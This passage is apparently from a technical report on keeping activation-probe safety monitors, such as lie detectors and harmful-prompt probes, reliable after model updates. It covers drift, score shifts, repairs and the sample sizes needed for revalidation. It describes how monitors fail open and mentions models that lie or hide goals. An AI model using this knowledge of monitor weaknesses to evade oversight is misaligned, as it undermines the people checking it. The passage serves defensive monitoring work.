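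Van Amsterdam (2025) points out in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a change in the share of positive cases need not affect AUROC. Diagnosis usually works backwards from symptoms to the disease that caused them. If the disease becomes rarer but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, AUROC stays the same and only calibration gets worse. Most monitors resemble diagnostic models, so an update that only makes lies rarer should not change AUROC. The evidence is mostly theory and simulation, since only 16 of the 1,170 published validations in the study concerned diagnostic models.

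A lab has to adapt these methods before using them on a monitor. The model-based AUROC relies on the probe's probabilities, so the lab should first recalibrate an overconfident probe on the old cases. A narrower spread of scores may mean that the cases are more alike or that the update made the activations smaller. A membership model would mostly detect the update itself if it compared old cases run through the old model with new cases run through the new one, so the lab has to run all the cases through the same model.

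### Two writers and two readers

Labs can do this in both directions, because any model can read any text. The lab gives the old and new models the same prompts, labels both sets of answers, and has each model read both sets. The frozen probe then scores four combinations. Below are two invented results:

| Text written by | Text read by | AUROC if behaviour changed | AUROC if encoding changed |
|---|---|---|---|
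| Old model | Old model | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old model | New model | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| New model | Old model | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| New model | New model | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A lab that tested each model only on its own text would see AUROC fall from 0.95 to 0.79 whether the model's behaviour or its encoding had changed. The middle rows distinguish the two cases. If behaviour changed, the new model's answers are hard to classify whichever model reads them. If encoding changed, the probe does badly on any text that the new model reads, including the old model's answers, which the probe used to classify well.

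The size of each effect is easy to calculate. Write A(w, r) for the AUROC on text from writer w read by model r. The effect of the new reader is

½ [A(old, new) − A(old, old) + A(new, new) − A(new, old)],

and the effect of the new writer is

½ [A(new, old) − A(old, old) + A(new, new) − A(old, new)].

In the first example these are −0.01 and −0.15, and in the second they are reversed. The averages can hide a combined effect. If the four values were 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.79, each effect would be −0.08, although neither change does much harm alone. This could happen if the new model had started to lie in a new way and encoded those lies differently.

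The lab must keep the old weights to run this test. It should also record the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold for each combination of weights and texts, since AUROC can't reveal a score shift. For a monitor of user requests, the two sets of texts are requests from before and after the release.

If the old model lied to hide a goal that the new model doesn't have, AUROC will fall when the new model reads those lies, even if the encoding is unchanged. The test therefore works best on lies that contradict something in the transcript or a fact that both models accept.

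### Does it matter who wrote the text?

The design assumes that a model processes another model's text much as it processes its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, give reasons to doubt this. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Five chat models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) at about 70 billion. A base model showed no such difference.

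Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's answers with those of a much smaller model. The directions that tracked uncertainty on the substituted answers were almost perpendicular to those that tracked it on the model's own answers. Two versions of one model probably write more alike than these two models do, and the study didn't test a safety probe. But a hallucination probe could be vulnerable to this kind of change if it relies on the model's uncertainty.

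Models can also show in their output that they notice text they didn't write. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model claims to have written a text. Adding or subtracting this direction made the model claim or deny authorship, regardless of who wrote the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where researchers inserted the start of an answer favouring colour-coded folders, and the model switched mid-answer to arguing for text labels.

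Detectors that read other models' text still work well. Obeso and colleagues ran the nearest published equivalent of the two-by-two design. They trained a hallucination probe for each of five models and tested each probe on answers from all five. A probe's AUROC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used seven models as readers, and their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 percentage points. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter reader located the start of hallucinations slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote them (0.242 against 0.221), though the writer did slightly better with simpler detectors.

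Each reader in these studies had its own detector, so the results show that the information is available to an outside reader, but not that a frozen probe would give the same scores. Obeso and colleagues also found that every probe did better on answers from smaller models than from larger ones, possibly because larger models get right some facts that a small reader hasn't learned. If the new model has learned more facts than the old one, that alone could make its answers harder for the old reader to assess.

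If a probe loses 0.05 whenever a model reads text it didn't write, and nothing else has changed, the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The loss cancels out of both averages only if it is equally large for both models. A safer control is to have both models read labelled answers from a third, unrelated model. Neither model is then reading its own text, so a difference between their results is better evidence that the encoding changed.

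### The remaining tests, cheapest first

**Same serving set-up and input format.** A lab should check these first, because a fault in how it runs the model would distort every later test. It can load the old weights into the new serving system and check that stored texts get the same scores as before. Shire and Kim did a similar check, in which their adapters reproduced the base model's activations exactly before any training. When the hardware changes, the lab should set a tolerance on the scores rather than require an exact match. On another type of graphics processor, only one of 17 layers matched exactly, but the false-positive rate hardly changed.

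The new model should also receive exactly the same input as the old one. Five of Shire and Kim's 16 public updates changed the configuration as well as the weights. The one that failed open, from Mistral-7B chat v0.1 to v0.2, changed how the model represents word positions and removed a limit on how far back each layer can attend. In three other updates the input text changed, for instance because the new chat format adds a default system message. Running the new model with and without that message would show how much the message contributes.

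**Benign scores.** Next, the lab runs its stored benign texts through both models and compares the mean and spread of the probe's scores, or applies the estimated-rate check. If the alarm rate has changed but AUROC on stored labelled texts hasn't, the fault is a score shift.

As with the refitted clinical benchmark, the lab can train a new probe on the new model's activations for the old labelled texts, then compare it with the frozen probe on held-out texts. If the new probe recovers the lost AUROC, as refitted probes usually did in Duan's tests, the cause is drift. If it doesn't, the signal may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

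A small neural network can help to show whether the signal has become non-linear, but it can also memorise its training texts. Even with linear probes, Rathmayr and colleagues found AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training texts than on test texts. Limiting the probe to 512 directions reduced the gap to about 0.01. The lab should therefore judge both the network and the linear probe on held-out texts, and train the same network on the old model for comparison. If the network beats the linear probe only on the new model, the signal has probably become non-linear.

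Refitting can also show why the new model's answers are harder to classify. The lab has the old model read those answers and trains a new probe on its activations for some of them. If the new probe does well on the rest, the answers contain a kind of case that the old probe didn't cover, such as omissions when it had learned to detect fabrications. If the new probe also does badly, the cases are harder or the labels are wrong.

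**A relabelled sample.** People check a sample of the labels against the new model's current answers and beliefs, since stale labels can make even a perfect detector look poor. Labels can also mislead when their error rate has not changed. Obeso and colleagues' labelling pipeline caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. Suppose a perfect detector faces labels with those error rates:

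| Share of details the model invented | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 5.4% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 36% | 2.5% | 0.67 |

The detector is perfect in both rows, but it seems to get worse when the model improves, because mistaken labels make up a larger share of the answers labeled as inventions. AUROC is independent of how common the positives are only if the labels are right. The labels on real answers are probably more accurate than the ones in these rows, since the probes in the study scored above 0.75, but the probes may also have learned some of the pipeline's mistakes.

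The lab can train a text-only classifier on the old cases and test it on old and new ones. If its AUROC falls as much as the probe's, the new cases are probably harder to judge from the text. If only the probe gets worse, the fault is more likely in the activations or the probe's weights. Crude features such as response length may explain part of a good score, so the lab should test them too. In Rathmayr and colleagues' question-answering data, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.71.

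A text-only classifier can match much of a probe's performance without using the same evidence. LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned text-only detector, scored 0.864 on Rathmayr and colleagues' test set, against 0.894 for their best probe. Averaging their outputs gave 0.924, so each caught some cases that the other missed.

**Results by category.** This test comes last because it needs enough labelled cases in every category. Clinical guidance from Riley and colleagues also recommends checking key subgroups. Separate results are useful partly because the overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in any category. MiniCheck, another text-only detector that Rathmayr and colleagues tested, scored 0.663 overall but only 0.490 to 0.605 within the three tasks. A detector can raise its overall AUROC by giving higher scores to a task where errors are common, even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones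 within that task. If an update made errors equally common in all tasks, the overall AUROC could fall even if the detector got no worse at any task.

Several faults can occur together, so it is worth testing further after finding one. The table shows the pattern each fault should produce when it occurs alone.

| Failure | Signature | Nearest rival | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | Stored texts get different scores in the new set-up | Drift | Run the old weights in the new set-up. A serving fault remains, but drift disappears. |
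| Score shift | AUROC is steady, but the alarm rate changes when the new model reads stored benign texts | Changed case mix | Run the same benign texts through both models. Only a score shift changes their scores. |
| Drift | AUROC falls on any text the new model reads | Lost or non-linear signal | Refit a linear probe. It recovers the loss only if the cause is drift. |
| Changed case mix | AUROC falls on the new model's text, whichever model reads it | Changed labels | Relabel a sample. The low AUROC remains if the cases have changed. |
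| Changed labels | AUROC is low against the stored labels, and people disagree with many of them | Changed case mix | Score the monitor against the fresh labels. AUROC recovers if the old labels were at fault. |
| Lost or non-linear signal | AUROC falls on any text the new model reads, and a linear refit doesn't recover it | Each other | Train a small neural network on both models. It beats the linear probe on the new model only if a non-linear signal remains. |

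## Which repair fits which failure?

Once a lab knows why a monitor failed, it can choose a repair that addresses the cause. The repair that takes the least work changes only the threshold, while the one that takes the most needs people to label new answers. Medical statisticians rank updates to a risk score in a similar order, from adjusting the intercept to rebuilding the score. Debray and colleagues repeat an established rule that people should measure how a model performs in a new setting before updating it for that setting.

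The table lists the repairs for a linear probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates. It omits serving faults because the lab should correct them in the serving system without changing the monitor.

| Repair | What the lab needs | Numbers to estimate | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 1 | Score shift |
| Re-standardise the activations | Stored prompts in the original mix of harmful and benign | 8,192 | Score shift, or coordinates stretched by different factors |
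| Realign the activations | Unlabelled texts run through both models | 8.4 million (Procrustes) or 16.8 million (ridge) | Drift |
| Refit the probe | Texts whose labels are still right | 4,097 | Drift |
| Collect new labels and retrain | Fresh answers and people to label them | 4,097 | Changed case mix or changed labels |
| Retire the monitor | Another safeguard | None | Lost signal |

Realignment requires estimating far more parameters than refitting does, but it needs no labels. The repairs are ordered by labelling effort because that is usually the larger burden for a lab.

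### A new threshold

To reset the threshold, the lab runs stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the frozen probe, and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share of them. As with the estimated-rate check, the prompts should resemble those that set the old threshold. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case* found that resetting on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

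Shire and Kim tried this repair on their nine first-phase cells, eight of which had failed closed. On benign prompts not used to set the new threshold, the average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target in every cell. The repair also worked when the scores were artificially shifted in either direction, but the nine cells don't include the one real update that failed open. Resetting the threshold once is less exact than these averages. With 1,000 prompts, the resulting rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a lab aiming for 1% could easily get 0.7% or 1.3%.

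Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. When Mistral-7B was updated from base to chat, a new threshold removed the extra false alarms, but detection remained lower than before the update, at 35% instead of 40% on the Aegis 2.0 prompts and 63% instead of 71% on WildGuardMix. In the other seven cells, detection ended close to its old level or above it.

A lab without known benign prompts might use live traffic instead. In quantile transfer, the lab measures what share of traffic scored above the old threshold before the update, then sets the new threshold to flag the same share afterwards. This gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target rate when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. But the method fails if misuse increases, because matching the old share then raises the threshold. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the monitor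 caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

A new threshold is also not enough if another part of the system uses the score. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, for example, the probe's score counts toward the final verdict, so a shift in the scores would carry through to the final score even after the lab had corrected the first threshold. One remedy, proposed here, is to map each new score s back to the old scale:

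s′ = μ0 + (s − μ1) × σ0/σ1,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before (0) and after (1) the update. This can't work for every update. Shire and Kim cite a proof in an anonymous submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, that no correction based only on unlabelled scores gives right probabilities after every possible change. They also used the equivalent formula to move the threshold of a different kind of detector, which scores prompts by similarity. On Qwen2.5, this cut its detection rate to at most 0.3% at layers 4 to 26.

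Anyone who can alter the stored reference prompts can also alter the repaired monitor, so the lab must protect them from tampering.

### New means and spreads

To re-standardise a probe, the lab runs reference texts through the updated model and replaces the probe's stored means and standard deviations, keeping its weights and threshold. This can correct coordinates that the update has shifted or stretched by different amounts, which a new threshold can't do, but it can't correct coordinates that the update has mixed together.

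The reference texts must contain harmful and benign cases in the same proportions as the original training set. Suppose a probe reads one coordinate, with a mean of 0 for benign texts and 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the training set has equal numbers of each, its overall mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.41. A threshold that flags 1% of benign texts lies at 2.33 on the raw scale, which is (2.33 − 1)/1.41 = 0.94 after standardisation. If the lab re-estimates the mean and standard deviation on benign texts alone, they become 0 and 1, and the threshold of 0.94 flags 17% of benign texts even if the model hasn't changed.

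Shire and Kim observed the same problem in real models:

| Reference texts | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the 1% target |
|---|---|
| The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Traffic with 1% harmful prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 4.7 to 9.8 |
| Traffic with 1% harmful prompts, WildGuardMix | 21.9 and 24.4 |

Re-standardising with purely benign reference texts also overshot. With either unsuitable reference, it was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells. Even with the right mix of texts, it was less accurate than re-setting the threshold, so it makes most sense when the lab suspects that different coordinates have changed by different amounts.

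A narrower version of re-standardising replaces only the means. In Shire and Kim's pooled results, this accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from full re-standardising. The estimate is unreliable because the improvement itself was too uncertain to calculate a share in five of the seven model pairs. They also report that *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, an anonymous submission, replaced the means after compressing a model and recovered most of the lost detection at the layers it highlighted.

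### Realigning the activations

To map the updated model's activations back to the old coordinates, the lab runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and subtracts each model's own average activation. Let X_old and X_new hold the results, with one row per text. The lab then looks for a matrix M that makes X_new·M as close as possible to X_old.

Ridge regression chooses the M that minimises

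‖X_new·M − X_old‖² + λ‖M‖².

The first term is the error in reproducing the old activations. The second penalizes large entries in M, more strongly when λ is larger. M can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates freely, so without the penalty it would also fit chance patterns in the reference texts.

Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same error but allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles unchanged. This means MᵀM must equal the identity matrix. The singular value decomposition X_newᵀ·X_old = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, M = UVᵀ. If an update has only swapped two coordinates, Procrustes can undo the swap exactly, but it can't undo a stretch.

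Neither method needs to transform activations while the monitor is running. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which uses Procrustes to attach one network's final classifier to another network, applies the map to the classifier's weights instead. For a probe with weights w and constant b on raw activations, the corresponding new values are

w̃ = M·w and b̃ = b + w·μ_old − w̃·μ_new,

where μ_old and μ_new are the two average activations. A lab that changes the weights but forgets the constant will shift every score.

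Realignment needs the old model, or stored activations from it, and assumes that the new model still carries the signal. It also preserves the old probe's blind spots, so a probe that learned to detect invented facts won't start detecting omissions. When the two models have different widths, a rectangular matrix or an anchored probe can replace Procrustes.

### All 111 repaired, yet the alarm rate was wrong

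Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using texts separate from those used to evaluate the probe. In 105 cells, the monitor wasn't stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding options of score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, or full retraining.

| Monitor | Cells repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 |
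| Harmful prompts | 27 |
| High-stakes situations | 24 |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 |

Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or restored AUROC above 0.70. Most repairs far exceeded this lenient threshold. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations made the probes much worse, as did maps fitted after shuffling the pairs of old and new activations. The gains therefore came from matching the two models' activations on the same texts.

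Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map on stored benign prompts, kept the old threshold, and checked whether the false-positive rate returned to within a factor of 1.5 of its 1% target. The table shows the number of cases in which the rate didn't.

| Updates | Still off target with ridge | Still off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
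| LoRA adapters | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Duan's rule depended only on the ranking of the scores, which a map can restore while leaving every score too high, too low or too spread out. This is consistent with Duan's finding that no cell needed score calibration, because a calibration that keeps the scores in order can't change AUROC. Under Duan's rule, it could never have repaired a cell where realignment had failed.

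The studies also tested monitors with different faults. Duan's 111 monitors had lost ranking ability, whereas Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked cases well, so realignment had no ranking ability to restore. The maps may have differed too, but Duan doesn't say how the map was fitted.

Each map could miss the target false-positive rate. Ridge regression tends to pull its predictions toward the average. Suppose the old benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the realigned scores have a standard deviation of 0.9. A threshold of 2.326, which used to flag 1% of benign texts, now flags 0.49%. Procrustes doesn't shrink the activations, but it can't correct an update that enlarges them. If the realigned scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the same threshold flags 2.6%. AUROC stays the same in both examples, provided that the harmful scores shrink or stretch in the same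 way.

Shire and Kim's evidence for shrinkage is mixed. In an early run, Procrustes gave more accurate false-positive rates than ridge, as they had predicted, but the spreads of the realigned scores fell outside their predicted ranges. With their main probes, Procrustes was better in only two of seven model pairs when they averaged over all layers and fitted the maps on both harmful and benign prompts. The table is therefore not evidence that Procrustes is always the better map.

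Other evidence on ranking is less encouraging. *Fighting the Drift*, as Shire and Kim summarise it, found that realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes across several stages of training, but sometimes fell short of the refit probe or did worse than the frozen one.

A lab that realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards, using benign prompts that it didn't use to fit the map. Shire and Kim tested the two repairs separately, so combining them is a proposal. Resetting the threshold matters most after ridge realignment, where a simple shift and stretch of the scores might not be enough. Changes in mean and spread explained the remaining error in every Procrustes case, but in only 56% to 63% of the ridge cases on public updates.

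### Refitting, relabelling and retiring

A lab that refits the probe must also set a new threshold. Refitting repairs drift, as shown by the near-complete recovery in Duan's tests. It can also make use of a signal that has become clearer. If the signal has become non-linear, the lab can use its labelled texts to train a small neural network.

For a misuse monitor that reads requests, refitting may well be the best first choice, because the old labels remain valid. Realignment is more useful when the lab has lost its labelled texts, isn't allowed to keep them, or needs a monitor while it prepares a new probe. Unlike re-setting the threshold, refitting carries the risk that the probe may learn a different signal from the old one, as happened to the probes that were perfect on honest answers and failed on lies. The lab should look at cases where the old and new probes disagree before it trusts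 the new one.

If the labels are out of date, a probe refitted on them will learn their errors. The lab instead has to collect new answers from the updated model, have people or a checked labelling system judge them, and train the probe on the results. It also has to do this when the model has started to deceive in a way that the old examples don't cover.

The lab should retire a probe only after other layers, token positions and probe designs have also failed. It should then stop relying on the probe's score and use another safeguard, such as a text classifier. In medicine, Binuya and colleagues found no methods for retiring even a single predictor that had lost its value.

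A clinical example shows why a successful repair can still leave a poor monitor. *External validation and update of the J-ACCESS model in an Italian cohort* (Petretta, Megna and colleagues, 2023) tested a Japanese model that predicts serious heart events on 3,623 patients in Naples. The model predicted too little risk overall, partly because 8.2% of the Italian patients had an event within three years, compared with 4.3% of the Japanese patients. Recalibration largely corrected the probabilities. But AUROC was 0.664 before any repair and only 0.666 after a complete refit, so the four predictors were not very informative.

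### Choosing the smallest sufficient repair

Medical statisticians have a formal way to decide how far to go. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, start with the largest update and ask whether each smaller one fits the new patients significantly worse. For a model with p weights, the steps are:

1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%.
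2. Compare a full refit with the old model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the old model.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has only a new intercept. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the new intercept.
4. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has a new intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use that version. If it is, use the refit.

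Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. Deviance measures how badly a model fits, and the test statistic is the smaller update's deviance minus the refit's. A refit always fits its own data at least as well as the smaller update, so the statistician compares this difference with what chance alone would produce. The degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters the refit estimates, which is p + 1, p and p − 1 in the three comparisons. Running the tests in this order keeps the false alarm rate near the chosen level. In simulations of models that needed no update, the procedure recommended an update in 5% to 8% of samples.

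The heart model has four weights, and its deviance on the Italian patients was 2,090. A new intercept lowered this to 2,015, a new intercept and slope to 1,962, and a refit to 1,960. The refit's deviance is 130 lower than the old model's and 55 lower than with the new intercept, both far more than chance would explain. It is only 2 lower than with the new intercept and slope, a difference that chance alone would often exceed. The procedure therefore stops at the new intercept and slope. The table adds three examples from Vergouwe and colleagues, with degrees of freedom in brackets.

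| Model | New patients | Refit against old model | Refit against new intercept | Refit against new intercept and slope | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious heart events | 3,623 | 130 (5) | 55 (4) | 2 (3) | Intercept and slope |
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 278 | 326 (8) | 7.3 (7) | Not needed | Intercept |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | 27 (9) | 27 (8) | 18 (7) | Refit |
| Bacterial infection in feverish children | 2,019 | 36 (13) | 34 (12) | 33 (11) | Refit |

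The prostate example shows the danger of refitting more than necessary. The old weights were right on average, with a calibration slope of 1.01, but 49% of the new patients had low-risk cancer, compared with 20% in the original data. A full refit would have improved the fit to the 278 men but made predictions too extreme for other patients, with an expected slope of 0.86. Refitting on only the first 100 men would have lowered the expected slope to 0.76.

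A weakness of the procedure is that even small improvements become statistically significant in large samples. In the fever example, the old model was already close to right and refitting raised AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77, but with 2,019 children the improvement was significant. A lab with 100,000 labelled prompts would almost always find a refit significantly better, whether or not the difference matters.

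The procedure can be used repeatedly without constant refitting. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, 24 quarterly reviews led to no change 12 times, a new intercept 3 times, a new intercept and slope 4 times, and a refit 5 times. A Dutch heart-valve study, *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, applied the procedure to two models that predict early death. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to models with more than two outcomes, which could suit a probe that separates inventions, omissions and honest answers.

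However, a lab can't use the test unchanged. A probe with 4,096 weights would need far more than 4,096 labelled cases for the usual significance calculation to be valid. Probes also need a penalty on their weights, and Vergouwe and colleagues warn that such penalties make the degrees of freedom hard to count.

The logic still carries over if the lab replaces the significance tests with results on held-out cases. It fits every candidate repair, gives each a new threshold at the same target rate, and picks the smallest repair whose recall is close enough to the refit probe's. Here are two invented updates to a monitor with a 1% target, where the lab will accept a loss of three percentage points:

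| Monitor | Score shift: false positives | Score shift: recall | Drift: false positives | Drift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 6% | 89% | 2% | 35% |
| New threshold | 1% | 74% | 1% | 27% |
| Realigned, new threshold | 1% | 74% | 1% | 71% |
| Refit, new threshold | 1% | 75% | 1% | 73% |

After the score shift, the lab should only reset the threshold, since a refit would add just one point of recall. After the drift, realignment is enough, but a new threshold isn't. This adaptation is a proposal, and comparing the repairs still requires labelled harmful cases, even when the chosen repair doesn't.

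### Keeping some cases back

Good results on the data used to fit a repair are not enough to justify putting it into service. A threshold set to flag 10 of 1,000 stored prompts will flag 1% of them by construction, even if they don't resemble live traffic. A ridge map with millions of entries can reproduce the activations it was fitted on and still do badly on new text. Vergouwe and colleagues likewise advise checking an updated clinical model by resampling or on new patients from the same population.

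A lab therefore needs separate sets of texts for fitting the map or probe, setting the threshold, choosing among repairs and measuring the final result. Near-copies of a prompt should all go into the same set, as in Shire and Kim's second phase, because otherwise the final test partly repeats the fitting data. If a lab tries five repairs and keeps the one that scores best, part of that score is probably luck, so the lab should measure that repair again on cases it did not use to choose.

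## How much evidence is enough to rely on the monitor again?

There is no established threshold for returning a revalidated monitor to service, and how much evidence a lab needs depends on what it wants the monitor for. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful safeguard among several, for which moderate accuracy is enough. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of escaping the lab's control. That requires much higher accuracy, measured more precisely. The sample sizes and margins proposed below are adapted from medical methods and are not established practice.

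### How many cases a test needs

A measured rate is only an estimate. If a lab measures a rate p on n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Only benign cases count towards n for the false-positive rate, and only harmful cases count for recall.

| Measured rate | Cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 1% | 1,000 benign | ±0.6 points |
| False positives, 1% | 5,000 benign | ±0.3 points |
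| False positives, 0.1% | 5,000 benign | ±0.09 points |
| Recall, 80% | 100 harmful | ±8 points |
| Recall, 80% | 400 harmful | ±4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The formula for the margin is only approximate when there are few alarms. If 10 of 1,000 benign texts raise an alarm, an exact calculation gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate, so the monitor could be meeting its 1% target or raising false alarms at nearly twice that rate. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and 1,000 rewordings of 50 prompts provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate prompts.

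Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, or ±5 points, for measures such as recall. At a recall of 80%, this takes 246 harmful cases. The same width would be useless for a false-positive rate of 1%, because the true rate could be 6%. A margin relative to the target rate makes more sense there. For a margin of a quarter of the rate, a lab needs about 6,100 benign cases at 1% and about 61,000 at 0.1%. For comparison, Shire and Kim measured false-positive rates on 6,000 benign prompts in their second phase.

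If 1% of traffic is harmful, a lab would have to label about 24,600 random conversations to find 246 harmful ones. It can avoid this by collecting harmful and benign cases separately, since neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends directly on how common harm is. The share of flags that are correct does depend on it, so the lab has to calculate that share using an estimate of how much live traffic is harmful.

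The clinical rule of thumb of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without can be too few, as can the stricter rule of 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies. They recommend calculating the sample size needed for each performance measure and using the largest. For the COVID-19 model, estimating the AUROC precisely enough required 347 patients, the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio 423, and the calibration slope 949, of whom 408 would have the outcome.

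For a monitor that only raises alarms, recall and the false-positive rate usually determine the sample size. The calibration slope also matters if another part of the system uses the score, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

A lab can now calculate the sample size for AUROC directly. Earlier researchers had thought this impossible and used software that tried one sample size after another. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, found seven equivalent formulas with the help of algebra software and AI models. The one they recommend is

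N = [Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ))] / 4,

with A = C(1 − C) / (SE² × φ(1 − φ)) and δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C).

Here C is the expected AUROC, φ is the share of positive cases, and SE is the target standard error, which is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. If the expected AUROC is 0.95 and half the texts are harmful, an interval of ±0.05 requires 80 texts, while ±0.01 requires about 1,950. The ±0.05 interval is too wide for revalidation because a fall of 0.05 is a big drop by Duan's criterion.

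These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which cases entered the test set. A refit probe's performance also depends on which cases the lab trained it on. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separated these two sources of uncertainty for one clinical model. The training sample accounted for 12% of the total variance in the Brier score, an accuracy measure, but 78% in the calibration slope. When the training sample dominates, a larger test set helps little, and the lab should train the probe on more cases.

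Confidence intervals do not account for wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check a public dataset of answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the answer the dataset listed as correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

### "No significant change" is not a pass

Suppose a monitor caught 80% of 50 harmful prompts before an update and catches 70% of another 50 afterwards. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 7. Because the interval includes zero, the change is not statistically significant, but the monitor may still have become much worse. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. If a lab accepted "no significant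 change" as a pass, testing fewer cases would make the monitor more likely to pass.

Medical researchers used to commonly make the mistake of claiming equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. Researchers made this mistake in 59 of them, and only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

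The established alternative is a non-inferiority test. Before seeing any results, the team sets a margin, which is the largest loss in performance it would accept. The new version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below that margin. With too few cases, the interval is wider and the test is harder to pass.

Labs can narrow the interval by running the same prompts through both models. Suppose the monitor caught 320 of 400 harmful prompts on the old model. On the new one it misses 20 of those but catches 12 that it used to miss, so recall falls from 80% to 78%. If b is the number of detections lost and c the number gained, the 95% margin of error for the change is

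1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 2.8 points here. The true loss could be as large as 4.8 points, which just passes if the lab accepts a loss of up to 5. With two separate sets of 400 prompts, the error would be 5.6 points and the possible loss 7.6, so the same monitor would fail.

One reasonable proposal is to require that the confidence intervals rule out both a recall loss of more than 5 points and a false-positive rate above 1.5 times the target. The monitor should meet both limits because lowering its threshold improves recall but also increases false positives. If a monitor with a 1% target flags exactly 1% of 1,000 benign prompts, it would fail, because its true false-positive rate could be 1.8%, which is above the 1.5% limit. It would pass with the same measured rate on 5,000 prompts, where the upper end of the interval is about 1.3%.

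A lab should explain whatever limits it chooses. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it. Axelsson describes a common guideline for choosing a margin. Researchers take the lower end of the 95% interval for the established treatment's advantage over a placebo, then allow the new treatment to lose at most half of that amount.

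A lab could use its existing text-only filter as the placebo. If the probe catches at least 8 points more harmful prompts than the filter at the same false-positive rate, the margin would be at most 4 points. That limit would prevent a probe from passing after losing its whole advantage over the filter.

### Small losses that add up

Even a good test can allow a gradual decline if the lab always compares the new monitor with the latest approved one. If each update lowers recall by 2 percentage points and the test allows a drop of up to 5, every update can pass while recall falls from 80% to 60% over ten updates. Drug trial researchers call this biocreep.

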